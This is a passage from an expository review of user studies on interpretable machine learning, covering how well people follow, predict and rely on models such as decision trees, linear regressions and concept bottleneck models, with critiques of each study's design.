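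A human-grounded evaluation uses a simplified task that lay people can do. For example, researchers could ask several hundred volunteers the questions in the table, or show people two explanations and ask which is better, as in the Pyreal comparisons. These studies are cheaper and can include more people, but a volunteer who doesn't treat patients may read a curve differently from a nurse.

A functionally grounded evaluation uses no human participants and instead measures a property of the model as a proxy for interpretability. For the GAM, this could be whether it has ten terms or fewer. M-CBM's average of five concepts per prediction is a measure of this type. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this kind of evaluation most appropriate after experiments with people have shown that the property matters.

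Most experiments on mental models are human-grounded. Several of them try to find out which properties a functionally grounded measure should count.

### How much calculation people can follow

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple addition test and said they had tried their best. Each person worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network with three neurons in its hidden layer. Participants saw the tree as a flow chart and the other two models as worksheets with a blank to fill in for each multiplication and sum.

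Participants first worked out the model's yes-or-no answer for one case. They then saw the same case with one number changed and had to give the new answer. For the regression and the network, they could see their earlier calculations but had no blanks for repeating them.

| Model | Original answer correct | Answer after the change correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77 percent | 77 percent | 64 percent |
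| Logistic regression | 64 percent | 62 percent | 46 percent |
| Neural network | 60 percent | 54 percent | 36 percent |

Guessing would score 50 percent in each of the first two columns. The ranking matches the usual view of these models, but the scores are low for people who had the procedure written out in front of them. More than a third got the logistic regression wrong, although researchers routinely call it interpretable. On the what-if question about the neural network, participants did no better than chance.

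Slack and colleagues also counted the operations a computer performs to reach each answer. A path through five branches of a tree takes 17 operations, and a path through ten takes 32. People took longer as the count rose, and some spent more than 30 minutes on a neural network. Their accuracy clearly fell for decision trees but showed no clear trend within the other two types, perhaps because the number of operations varied less in those models. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle beyond about 100 operations, but only the neural networks required that many, so the difficulty may have come from the type of model.

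The features in this study were the letters a to e, with made-up values. This stopped participants from using what they already knew, but it also removed everything that makes a feature human-understandable. A nurse who calculates that dangerously low oxygen makes a patient safer will probably check her sum, whereas nobody can tell whether "b: −17" ought to raise the answer. The results are therefore good evidence about following a procedure and weak evidence about the value of familiar features. (In the apartment-price experiments covered in the next section, people also predicted a model's output best when they could see its calculation.)

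### Newly defined terms

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) compared length with two other kinds of complexity, using decision sets, which are collections of rules that each link a condition to an output. The rules recommended food or medicine to imaginary aliens, so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. For example, a rule might recommend spices or vegetables if an alien is calm, or if it is nodding and the weather is sunny.

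The researchers ran six experiments and recruited 150 people for each. They kept 367 of the 900, mainly because many failed the practice questions. Participants had to predict a recommendation, check whether a given recommendation fitted the rules, or say whether it would still be right after one fact changed. Across the experiments, the researchers varied three things:

- the number of rules, from two to ten, and the length of their outputs;
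- the number of newly defined terms, from one to five;
- how often the same condition appeared in different rules.

New terms slowed people down most, each adding about six seconds to an answer, compared with about one second for an extra rule. Between the simplest version and the most complex, new terms added roughly 20 seconds and extra length added roughly 10. Repeated conditions made little difference. Participants were 8 to 13 seconds faster when conditions were written out wherever they applied than when a named term replaced them, though the researchers had expected the named term to save time.

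This seems to conflict with the online teachers' preference for broad features such as "participation". The difference is probably that the teachers already knew the idea, whereas the study's participants had to learn each term and then look it up. Combining living alone and missed appointments into a "social fragility index" may shorten the hospital's display, but the nurse then has to learn the index's definition.

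None of the three kinds of complexity significantly reduced accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they think the difficulty slowed participants down instead. Excluding people who failed the practice questions probably also raised the scores. The extra time still matters in practice, because 20 more seconds on each of Ben's forty discharges would take up more than 13 minutes of his shift, and he might well stop reading the rules. What-if questions were the hardest part of the study, and participants answered them significantly less accurately than they predicted the output.

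### How many concepts

Concept models pose another difficulty, because a person has to find the concepts in the image before using them. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that explains the prediction "bedroom" as a weighted sum of 37 concepts, including +4.2 for a bed, −1.5 for a coffee table and +1.3 for sky.

The researchers tested such sums on 125 people. The sums imitated a black box that classifies scenes, but they had the same form as the second half of a concept bottleneck model. Participants ticked the concepts they could see in a photograph, and the software used the ticks to score four possible scenes. A comparison group saw example photographs of each scene instead of concepts.

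| Explanation | Share of the concepts present that people recognised | Median time per image | Model's prediction identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 72 percent | 17 seconds | 65 percent |
| 16 concepts | 61 percent | 28 seconds | 63 percent |
| 32 concepts | 57 percent | 46 seconds | 64 percent |
| Example photographs | – | 12 seconds | 60 percent |

For the concept groups, the last column shows how often the person's ticks gave the highest score to the scene the model had predicted. The researchers used only photographs for which the true concepts gave the model's answer, so this figure would have been 100 percent if people had recognised every concept correctly. All the errors therefore came from misjudging what was in the picture.

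The paper concludes that explanations should use no more than 32 concepts. This limit is based largely on participants' preferences. When participants saw how well explanations of different lengths matched the model, 82 percent chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6 percent chose 64. But they were about equally good at identifying the prediction with 8 concepts as with 32, and nobody did the task with more. People clearly took more time with longer lists and overlooked more, so keeping the lists short makes sense, but the experiment did not find a length at which people stop understanding the explanations.

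The figures for eight concepts may matter more, because even with this short list, people missed more than a quarter of the concepts present. Koh and colleagues simulated corrections using only true concept values, whereas these participants would have supplied many wrong ones. However, the participants were online workers identifying household objects. A radiologist looking for bone spurs might do much better, or might do worse if spurs are harder to see than household objects.

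### Curves compared with heat maps

The GAMs described earlier often need pairwise terms, which users see as heat maps. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* reports a study that compared these heat maps with CALM's separate curves for working days and days off. The 25 participants ranged from novices to experts in machine learning. They answered two multiple-choice questions about how a change in the hour affects predicted bicycle rentals, once with each display.

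Participants got 54 percent right with the curves and 34 percent with the heat maps. Most of the difference came from a question about how long the prediction takes to fall by 50 rentals, which ten people answered correctly with the curves and three with the heat maps. On the other question, the figures were 17 and 14. Experience didn't help with heat maps. The 13 participants who called themselves advanced or expert scored 65 percent with the curves but 31 percent with the heat maps.

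The design favoured the curves in at least one respect, because participants had instructions and five warm-up questions on a small artificial model before using them, but no such warm-up for the heat maps. Everyone also used the curves first, so tiredness may have lowered the heat-map scores, although practice with the questions could have raised them. The usual solution is counterbalancing, where half the participants start with each display. The study did not do this, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. With only two questions and 25 people, the size of the advantage is very uncertain.

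With CALM, participants answered 83 percent of the warm-up questions correctly, but only 54 percent of those about bicycle rentals. A test on a toy model can evidently overstate how well people will do with a real one.

### Simple explanations and complete ones

These experiments suggest that designers should show less, but a much smaller and older study reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Kulesza and colleagues built a music recommender and explained its choices to 17 people without a background in computer science. From about 200,000 listeners, the system found the 15 whose habits best matched each person's favourite artists, and took artists from them. It then used 100 decision trees to choose songs by those artists.

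The researchers varied two properties of the explanations. Soundness is how accurately each part of an explanation describes the system, and completeness is how much of the system the explanation covers. The soundest version showed participants a sample of the actual trees. A less sound version showed one tree trained to imitate all 100, and the least sound version showed an imitation that used a single feature. The most complete versions included all 15 similar listeners, the system's certainty and a chart of the whole process. The least complete left out the chart and the certainty and showed only five listeners.

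After each song, up to eight in total, a researcher asked participants why the system had recommended it. They also answered a questionnaire at the end. Their score was the number of correct statements minus the number of incorrect ones, converted to a scale from 0 to 10.

The group with the soundest and most complete explanations had three of the four highest scores, and only its members correctly described how the system chose songs. Kulesza and colleagues had expected these explanations to overwhelm people and a medium version to work best, but most of the medium group scored near the bottom. They concluded that completeness mattered more than soundness. Participants also found very unsound explanations more mentally demanding and lost trust in them.

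With 17 people in four groups, one or two unusually attentive participants could have produced this pattern. A fuller explanation also gives people more true statements to repeat. The result is still compatible with the later work on complexity. Lage's participants had to search through additional rules and terms to answer one question, while the music listeners learned about parts of the system that the shorter explanations left out. The listeners also had a whole session and a researcher prompting them to think. A nurse might benefit from a full account of the hospital model during training, even if she needs only four lines on the ward.

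The study also has some bearing on Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations. The single tree imitated the real system in the way that a post-hoc explanation imitates a black box, and people who saw it mostly formed poor mental models. But their explanation was also less complete, so the experiment can't attribute the result to imitation alone. (The researchers wanted users to understand the system well enough to correct it, an aim that comes up again in the section on adjusting models.)

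### Errors that people can learn

Some patterns of errors are probably easier to learn than others. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) gives a simple definition of a mental model of errors:

m: x → {T, F}

A researcher can compare a person's beliefs about which cases the system will get right with the system's actual record. Suppose a model is wrong about 20 of 100 patients, and a nurse marks 25 of its predictions as doubtful. If 15 of those 25 are wrong, she has found three-quarters of the errors and doubted 10 of the 80 correct predictions.

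In related experiments, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found that three properties affect people's mental models and how well the person and the system perform together. Parsimony is how simply someone could describe the cases the system gets wrong. "Dialysis patients" is a more parsimonious description than "dialysis patients under 40 who arrived on a weekend without a referral". Stochasticity is how random the errors are within the group described. If the model is wrong about every dialysis patient, a nurse may notice after a few cases, but if it is wrong about half of them, she will also see successes that suggest nothing is wrong. Dimensionality is the number of features in the task. More features give her more possible patterns to consider.

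A readable model that uses four features keeps the dimensionality low, but its errors may still depend on something the score leaves out, such as whether a patient is on dialysis.

People who know when a system fails may be able to prevent the failure, not just ignore the system. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a study in which researchers planted faults in a system that commanded troops in a combat game. In one version, the troops stopped attacking if an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Participants who understood a fault were better at choosing when to use the system. They could also prevent this fault by moving their own units to draw the enemy out of that quarter. The paper suggests that a simpler, more consistent system may therefore be a better partner than a more capable one.

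Bansal, Nushi and colleagues also argue in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* that predictable performance may be worth a slight loss of accuracy. Suppose one model judges 90 percent of patients correctly and its errors follow no pattern. Another judges 88 percent correctly, and the 12 percent it gets wrong are a group that the nurse can recognise. If she takes over that group and judges three-quarters of them correctly, she and the second model will together judge 97 percent of patients correctly. With the first model, she can't tell when to step in.

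This calculation assumes that she learns the pattern, an assumption that needs testing. *Navigating AI Errors* (July 2026) said that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI errors.

### Why feeling that one understands is poor evidence

Asking people whether they understand a model is much easier than testing them, but a wrong belief can feel exactly like a right one. The nurse who wrongly thinks that moving in with a daughter would lower a patient's risk by five points reached that conclusion by reading the display and connecting it with something she knows about the world, so she will honestly say yes if a questionnaire asks whether the score makes sense to her.

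Familiar features may make this worse, because people use what they already believe about a feature such as living alone to fill in what the model leaves out, which they couldn't do with a feature called x12. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) identifies this kind of mistake, in which users infer something incorrect that the explanation never stated. It proposes pairing explanations so that one covers what the other leaves open. For the hospital score, a second display could list patients who lived with family and still came back.

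Expertise does not reliably protect users from forming the wrong mental model. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur and colleagues (2020) found that data scientists misread displays of GAMs and feature attributions and trusted them too much, even though they might be expected to check such displays for everyone else.

Experience with a system does not necessarily correct a user's wrong beliefs about it. Kulesza and colleagues cite an earlier study in which users of a system that predicted when office workers would be available often fitted contradictory evidence into their existing mental models. They also cite a study in which explanations of a recommender led people to believe they understood it, although nobody had tested whether they did.

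In the experiments that measured both opinion and performance, the two sometimes diverged. Participants in the CALM study felt more confident with the curves than with the heat maps and did in fact do better with them, but they still got nearly half the answers wrong. The people who worked with decision sets rated the slower versions as harder to use, so their ratings did reflect effort. But those versions did not make them significantly less accurate. (Online workers also have a reason to prefer quick tasks, since finishing sooner means a higher hourly wage.)

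A low rating on a scale like the one Rossberg and her co-authors developed is useful, because someone who says that a feature makes no sense is probably right. A high rating still needs checking, for example by asking users how confident they are in each answer to a what-if question. If the nurse is 90 percent sure on average but right only 60 percent of the time, the display has left her overconfident in her understanding, and she may rely on the model when she should be checking it.

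## Testing whether users rely on the model when they should

Someone can understand a model well and still follow it when it is wrong, or ignore it when it is right. Researchers study reliance by giving people cases with known answers, showing them a model's predictions and recording their decisions. The findings depend heavily on how researchers measure reliance and which groups they compare.

### Three measures of reliance

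Agreement is the share of cases in which a person's final answer matches the model's. When the answers are numbers, researchers measure the distance between the two answers. Both measures are easy to calculate, but people also agree with a model by coincidence. In a trial on sparrows described below, participants who never saw the model's predictions still matched about 65 percent of them.

Weight of advice, described earlier, reduces this problem by taking the person's first estimate into account. As a formula, with u1 for the first estimate, u2 for the final one and m for the prediction:

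weight of advice = |u2 − u1| / |m − u1|

Suppose a model values an apartment at $1,000,000. Maria first guesses $600,000 and, after seeing the prediction, settles on $900,000. She has moved $300,000 of the $400,000 between her guess and the prediction, so her weight of advice is 0.75. Tom guesses $900,000 and keeps that answer after seeing the prediction, so his weight of advice is 0. Both final answers are $100,000 below the prediction, so a researcher who saw only those answers couldn't tell that Maria had used the prediction and Tom hadn't.

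Weight of advice is undefined for anyone whose first guess equals the model's prediction. It also doesn't distinguish moving toward the prediction from moving away from it, so if Tom lowered his estimate to $800,000, he would score 1, the same as if he had adopted the model's figure.

A high weight of advice is good only if the advice is good. To measure appropriate reliance, researchers can split people's accuracy by whether the model was right. For a model that is right in 80 percent of cases,

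overall accuracy = 0.8 × (accuracy when the model is right) + 0.2 × (accuracy when it is wrong)

If a model is right on 80 percent of questions with two possible answers, someone who copies every prediction scores 80 percent overall, with 100 percent on the questions the model gets right and 0 percent on those it gets wrong. Relying on the model too little lowers accuracy when the model is right, and relying on it too much lowers accuracy when it is wrong.

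A test therefore has to include cases that the model gets wrong, because otherwise people who copy every prediction would appear to have perfect judgement. It also needs a group that works without the model, to show how many of those cases people would get right anyway. If that group gets 70 percent of them right, and people who see the predictions override only 60 percent of the model's errors, the predictions have misled some people. A label-only group, which sees only the predictions, is just as important. Accurate predictions should improve people's answers even without a readable display, so researchers can credit the display only with any further improvement.

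### Apartment prices

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for. They saw eight facts about each apartment, including the number of bedrooms and bathrooms, the floor area and the distance from the subway. Most also saw a linear regression's prediction of the price.

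The researchers varied only how they presented this model. Some participants saw a model with two features, and others saw one with all eight. In each group, some saw the weights (a "clear" model) and others saw only the input features and the predicted price. The researchers had built the two models to give the same rounded price for almost every apartment in the study, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the display.

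The two-feature model was simple enough to work out on paper:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Participants in the first three experiments estimated the prices of ten typical apartments and two odd ones. The odder one was invented and had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model's price for it was $1,516,000, which the display rounded to $1.5 million. With one bathroom, the price would be $816,000. The model adds $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms even though the apartment has only one bedroom, so a sensible participant should estimate a much lower price.

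The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group without a model. Participants practised on ten apartments and learned the true price of each. In the main part, those with a model guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. The researchers expected people to find the clear two-feature model easiest to predict and to follow it more closely. They also expected the groups to differ in how well they corrected the model on the odd apartments, but did not predict which would do better. People who understand a model may notice its mistake but may also be more inclined to believe it.

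The second experiment repeated the first with prices divided by ten, in case New York's prices had confused people. The table gives standardised differences for all four experiments. A standardised difference is the gap between two groups divided by the typical spread among participants. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The values in the table are approximate conversions of the published test statistics.

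| Experiment | Participants | Guessing the model's prediction: clear two-feature model against the other three | Following it on typical apartments: clear two-feature against black-box eight-feature | Correcting the three-bathroom apartment: clear against black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New York prices | 1,250 | 0.9 better | Under 0.1, not significant | 0.2 worse |
| 2. Prices divided by ten | 750 | 1.0 better | Under 0.1, not significant | 0.3 worse |
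| 3. Own estimate first | 1,000 | – | Under 0.1, not significant | No significant difference |
| 4. Warning about odd apartments | 800 | – | – | 0.4 worse without the warning, no significant difference with it |

Seeing the weights of the two-feature model made people much better at predicting its output, but it did not make them follow the model more closely, and it made them slightly worse at correcting a large mistake. A small sample is unlikely to explain the lack of an effect on how closely people followed the model, since the researchers recruited enough people in the first experiment to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a $50,000 difference.

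Participants in the first experiment also said they were more confident in the clear two-feature model than in the black-box eight-feature one, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but they did not rely on it more. In the second experiment, the difference in confidence was not significant.

Of the four models, the clear eight-feature one produced the worst results in the first two experiments. People who saw it were least accurate at predicting its output, strayed furthest from its predictions on typical apartments and made the least accurate price estimates. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance, so it deserves less weight than the results in the table, although both experiments showed the same pattern. Showing people the calculation evidently doesn't help if it contains more numbers than they will use.

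Having a model affected participants' accuracy more than how the model was presented. On typical apartments, participants with any of the four models were more accurate than those without one but less accurate than the model itself, so on average they would have done better to copy its predictions. On the real unusual apartment, which had one bedroom and two bathrooms, participants without a model came closest to the true price, followed by those with a model and then the model itself.

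### Why the third experiment came out differently

The third experiment measured weight of advice, so it needed people's estimates of each apartment's price before they knew the model's prediction. In a pilot, participants gave a first estimate for each apartment just before seeing its prediction. Those with the clear two-feature model made first estimates that were already close to the predictions. They had apparently learned the model's prices per bathroom and per square foot from earlier apartments and were applying them. This may be a benefit of a simple model, but it makes weight of advice unreliable, because people whose first estimates already reflect the model's advice have little reason to change them after seeing the prediction.

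The researchers therefore collected first estimates for all 12 apartments before mentioning a model. Weight of advice did not differ significantly between the clear two-feature model and the black-box eight-feature one. Attributing the black-box predictions to a human expert rather than a model also made no significant difference.

In the third experiment, people who saw the weights were no worse at correcting the model's mistakes on the odd apartments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer two explanations for the change. One is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, participants could see their guess of the model's prediction when they estimated the price. People with the clear two-feature model guessed its predictions well, so for the odd apartment they had a number near $1.5 million in front of them. In the third experiment,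 participants saw their own first estimate instead. The other explanation is information overload, in which the weights distract people from the apartment itself. Participants in the third experiment first saw each apartment without the weights, so they had a better chance of noticing the three bathrooms.

The fourth experiment used only the two-feature model and did not ask participants to guess its prediction. When they reached an odd apartment, half the participants saw a message in red saying that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and asking them to take it into account. Participants who saw the model's weights again corrected it less than those who did not, but the difference was not significant among those shown the message. The message also made people depart further from the model's price overall, by about 0.3 on the standardised scale.

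The disadvantage returned without the guessing step, so that form of anchoring can't be the whole explanation. Overload fits the results better, but the experiment doesn't prove it, and a model with two weights and a constant gives people little to process. People may instead have checked that the sum was right and taken this as a sign that the price was right. But if a visible sum made any price more convincing, one would expect them to follow the clear model more on typical apartments too, and they did not. The message also told participants what to pay attention to, so it would probably have changed their answers whatever the cause.

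These experiments tested one kind of model on one task, with only two odd apartments per experiment. Participants received between $1.00 and $2.50 however well they did, so they had little to lose by trusting a bad prediction. They could also see six facts that the two-feature model didn't use. In the 2021 version of the paper, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues relate this to the "broken leg problem", named after the example of a model that predicts well how often people go to the cinema but has no data on whether someone has just broken a leg. Participants may have thought the two-feature model was too crude to follow, because nobody had told them that the other six facts would barely improve it.

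### Fraudulent emails and two kinds of sparrow

Participants could read the weights in the apartment model but not change them. A concept bottleneck model also lets users correct the concepts it has detected and see whether the label changes. Bogani and colleagues tested whether this helps in two trials with 705 participants after exclusions. One trial used their email model and the other used their sparrow model, each with six concepts.

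Each trial divided participants into four groups. The first worked unaided. The second, the label-only group, saw the model's answer. The third also saw which concepts the model had detected, and the fourth could also switch those concepts on or off. Everyone classified ten items without learning whether they were right. In the groups that saw the model's answers, exactly eight of the ten were correct. The five most accurate people in each group won £5, and the instructions warned that blind trust in the system could lower their accuracy.

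| Group | Emails, all | Sparrows, all | Sparrows, model right | Sparrows, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 76 percent | 73 percent | 74 percent | about 69 percent |
| Label only | 81 percent | 79 percent | 85 percent | about 55 percent |
| Concepts shown | 83 percent | 82 percent | 90 percent | about 50 percent |
| Concepts editable | 83 percent | 83 percent | 89 percent | 60 percent |
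| Model alone | 80 percent | 80 percent | 100 percent | 0 percent |

The figures marked "about" follow from the other two sparrow columns and the eight-to-two split. For people who could edit concepts, the published figures fit together like this:

0.8 × 89 + 0.2 × 60 = 71.2 + 12 = 83.2 percent

That is only about three points better than copying the model every time. These participants gave up 11 points on the photographs the model got right and gained 60 on the ones it got wrong, but there were four times as many of the former. Their 60 percent is also below the 69 percent or so that unaided people managed on the same kind of photograph, so even with editable concepts the model's wrong answers seem to have misled some of them. (None of the differences on the model's errors in the sparrow trial was statistically significant.)

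In the sparrow trial, both groups that saw concepts did significantly better than the unaided group, and the label-only group did not. But when Bogani and colleagues compared the concept groups directly with the label-only group, the differences of three and four points could easily have arisen by chance.

In the email trial, all three groups with a model did better than the group without one, and they performed about equally well. Concepts did help when the model was wrong. People who saw concepts but couldn't edit them got 68 percent of those emails right, compared with 55 percent in the label-only group, a barely significant difference. But each participant saw only two errors, drawn from a pool of six emails or four photographs, so a few unusual items could strongly affect the results.

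### The people who never intervened

About a third of the participants who could edit concepts never did so (30 of 86 in the sparrow trial and 31 of 87 in the email trial). Excluding the 30 from the sparrow trial raised that group's accuracy from 83 to 86 percent. The case that editable concepts improve on a plain prediction depends on this exclusion, because the group's advantage over the label-only group, which scored 79 percent, was not statistically significant without it. Even with the exclusion, the p-value was 0.049, just below the usual limit of 0.05.

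The exclusion is a problem because it undoes the random assignment. People who click on the concepts may be more careful, and the label-only group presumably included careless people too, whom nobody could identify because they had nothing to click on. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that self-selection is unlikely to explain everything, because the same exclusion produced no comparable improvement in the email trial.

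Their statistical tables make this reply less convincing. Before the exclusion, the odds of a correct answer in the editable group were 1.98 times those of the unaided group for sparrows and 1.65 times for emails. After the exclusion, they were 2.69 and 2.04 times. The ratio rose by about a third for sparrows and a quarter for emails, as one would expect if more careful people did better at both tasks.

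Comparing the same people's answers with and without a changed concept gives better evidence. Among participants who changed a concept at least once, the odds of a correct answer were almost three times as high for photographs on which they had done so. The calculation adjusted for differences between people and between photographs, so the result can't be explained by some people being more careful in general. But participants chose when to intervene, and may have done so when they could see a bird's markings well and already knew the answer. In the email trial, changing a concept made no significant difference.

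After the exclusion, accuracy rose from 83 to 86 percent, and more of that gain came from photographs the model had classified correctly than from its errors. Bogani and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to the errors, on which accuracy rose from 60 to 65 percent, compared with 89 to 91 percent on the other photographs. But there were far fewer errors, so the five-point rise added 1.0 point to the total and the two-point rise added 1.6. The remaining participants were significantly better than the label-only group only on photographs the model had classified correctly. Editing concepts may therefore do as much to reassure people about good predictions as to help them catch bad ones.

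Attention checks caused another imbalance. In the sparrow trial, 196 of the 551 original participants failed at least one check, and 130 of those were in the unaided group, perhaps because people who had only a photograph skipped the text containing the checks. The researchers then assigned the last 151 participants to particular groups to even out the numbers. Their results held when they analysed only the first 400, who were randomly assigned, but the checks had excluded more people from the unaided group, so those who remained in it may have been unusually attentive.

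### Why editing concepts helped with birds

The researchers had chosen two tasks that differed in how familiar they were and how objective their concepts were. Most people know what a fraudulent email looks like, but "operational tone" is a matter of opinion. Anyone can look for stripes on a bird's chest, though few people can name a Savannah sparrow. When two of the researchers labelled the concepts independently, they agreed on 90 percent of the labels for the birds and 74 percent for the emails. Participants also used the editing feature more selectively with birds, changing 33 percent of wrongly detected concepts and 5 percent of correctly detected ones, compared with 22 percent and 9 percent for emails.

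Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept bottleneck models work best when the task is hard, the concepts are easy to recognise and users take an active part. Results in their technical appendix suggest that it also matters how much correcting the concepts improves the model's predictions. The sparrow model classified 81.4 percent of 59 test photographs correctly using the concept values it had detected itself, and all of them when given the true values. The email model improved only from 92.3 to 93 percent, because its mistakes came mostly from how it combined the six concepts or from things they did not cover. Participants who corrected every concept in the emails would therefore still have received almost as many wrong answers.

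The researchers also measured trust with eight questions. Average trust did not differ significantly between the three groups that had a model in either trial. After removing people who never intervened, the researchers found one difference: those who had edited concepts, and had seen the system miss things, agreed less than the label-only group that the system could outperform a novice. On a seven-point scale, their median ratings were 3.5 against 4 for emails and 4 against 5 for sparrows. In the sparrow trial, people with editable concepts were also more confident in their own answers than unaided people were.

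Visible mistakes can also lead people to reject good predictions. In an exploratory analysis of the sparrow trial, the researchers counted the wrongly detected concepts in photographs whose species the model had identified correctly. As this number rose, people who could see the concepts but not edit them seemed to follow the model less, while those who could edit them did not. The two trends differed significantly, but neither was significant on its own. A user who sees "striped chest" marked as absent from an obviously striped bird has a sensible reason to doubt the predicted species, even when it is correct.

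### Dermatologists and blackjack players

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) had already tested concept bottleneck models with experts. Twelve doctors and trainees with experience in dermatology had to distinguish malignant melanoma from seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth, in ten photographs. The model classified 70 percent of them correctly. All 12 participants could change the model's concept values with sliders, and half also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the model.

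The paper uses agreement with the model as a proxy for trust. When the doctors left the concepts alone, they agreed with the model's diagnosis 81.8 percent of the time, above its 70 percent accuracy. When they changed a concept, they agreed with the model's original diagnosis 65.6 percent of the time. Furby and colleagues interpret this as a sign that interventions help people match their trust to the model's accuracy, while people who don't intervene trust it too much.

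The figures don't support that interpretation well. A doctor can agree with a 70 percent accurate model 70 percent of the time and still follow it every time it is wrong. The direction of causation is also doubtful, because doctors are most likely to use the sliders when they already disagree with the diagnosis. The doctors who used them were hardly more accurate than those who did not (78.6 versus 78.0 percent).

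As a group, the doctors were right 78.3 percent of the time, eight points better than the model. They might have done equally well without the model, but the study had no unaided group. Bogani and colleagues make this criticism and add that the study also lacked a group that saw only the label and a group that saw the concepts but couldn't change them. The study therefore can't separate the effects of the prediction, the concepts and the sliders. The doctors also had no patient history and only one photograph of each growth, which makes the task less like their normal work.

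The second study involved 104 people, mostly university staff and students, who played 15 games of blackjack. A model recognised the cards and suggested a move, using concepts such as the total value of the player's hand. Half the players had an accurate model. The other half had a model that the researchers deliberately weakened by training it with a different design for the aces and sevens. A published strategy guide defined the correct move.

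| | Accurate model | Weakened model |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, on test images | 98.9 percent | 81.3 percent |
| Players with label only: agreement | 79.8 percent | 70.4 percent |
| Players with label only: accuracy | 84.6 percent | 78.1 percent |
| Players who saw concepts: agreement | 84.5 percent | 73.9 percent |
| Players who saw concepts: accuracy | 91.0 percent | 81.4 percent |

Players with the accurate model clearly relied on it too little, since copying nearly every suggestion would have brought them close to perfect play. Showing concepts increased both agreement and accuracy, and each result was just significant on a one-sided test. (The comparison with the model alone is rough, because its accuracy comes from test images and not from the hands people played. The paper itself compares agreement with 99.8 and 96.4 percent, but these are the models' scores for detecting concepts,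 not for choosing moves.)

The sliders had less effect. Of the 52 players who had them, 23 used them, and their accuracy was not significantly higher. When players changed concepts, they agreed with the model's original suggestion 76.7 percent of the time, practically the same as the 77.1 percent for players who made no changes. Agreement rises to 86.7 percent if it includes any suggestion the model made while they adjusted the sliders. But a player can adjust the sliders until the model suggests the move she wanted to make, so this kind of agreement is weak evidence about whether she trusts it.

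Bogani and colleagues object that 13 players per group is too few and that blackjack is not a typical use for these models. They also criticise the sliders for allowing intermediate values for facts that can only be true or false, such as whether the dealer's card is worth ten. Instead of including an unaided group, the study had players play one game without the model. They got 74.4 percent of moves right in that game, but they always played it first, so later improvement may simply be due to practice.

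Furby and colleagues also report that in most cases, when people corrected the model's concepts, the concepts became more accurate but the model's diagnosis or move did not improve, and sometimes it got worse. The weakened blackjack model was the exception. The simulated corrections by Koh and colleagues had worked much better, but real users correct only a few concepts, make mistakes, and sometimes move a slider just to see what will happen. The doctors may also have weighted the concepts differently from the model.

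The players' ratings of the explanations were not very informative. The average score on a questionnaire about explanation quality (from 0 to 1) was 0.75, and players who had the accurate model and received no explanation gave 0.74.

### Which mistakes people can catch

The apartment experiments suggest that showing users a model's calculation can make them slightly worse at judging when to rely on it, while the sparrow trial suggests that showing them its concepts may make them slightly better. The results may differ partly because people had to find different kinds of mistakes.

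In the apartment experiments, the sum and all the features were correct, including the apartment's three bathrooms. The mistake was the weight of $350,000 per bathroom, which is reasonable for most apartments but absurd for this one. Participants had to use their own knowledge of property to catch it, and those who saw the weight did no better than those who didn't. In the sparrow trial, the weights were fine and the mistakes were in the concepts, which participants could check against the photograph even if they knew nothing about sparrows. Neither check could catch most of the email model's mistakes, and editing its concepts did not make people more accurate.

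If this explanation is right, readable features mainly help users find wrong inputs. A nurse reading the hospital score would probably notice that one of her patient's two admissions was for a planned cataract operation. She would be much less likely to notice that the score is too low for young dialysis patients, since every number shown for them is correct. No single experiment has tested this explanation, and the studies also differed in displays, tasks and participants.

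People's attention to the case itself, and not just to the model's account of it, may matter as much. The disadvantage of a clear model disappeared when participants had already estimated the price themselves, and also when a message pointed out the unusual number of bathrooms. Both gave participants a reason to examine the case. Changing a concept does too, because the user has to look at the photograph.

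Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues therefore suggest that designers could ask users for their own prediction first, hide the model's weights until someone asks to see them, and warn users about unusual cases. Asking for a prediction first would take a nurse with forty discharges a lot of time. A warning takes less, but the researchers wrote theirs knowing which apartments were unusual, whereas a hospital would need software to recognise such cases. For the dialysis patients, the software could count similar people in the past data and show the nurse a warning that the score is based on almost no similar cases.

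## How the features shown change trust

Whether a nurse heeds a warning like this depends partly on how much she already trusts the score. That trust may come from the features on the screen, long before she has seen enough patients to know how often the model is right. Her trust is justified if it rises and falls with the quality of the model. To find out how features affect trust, researchers can keep the model the same and change only what people see of it.

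### Reasons that look sensible

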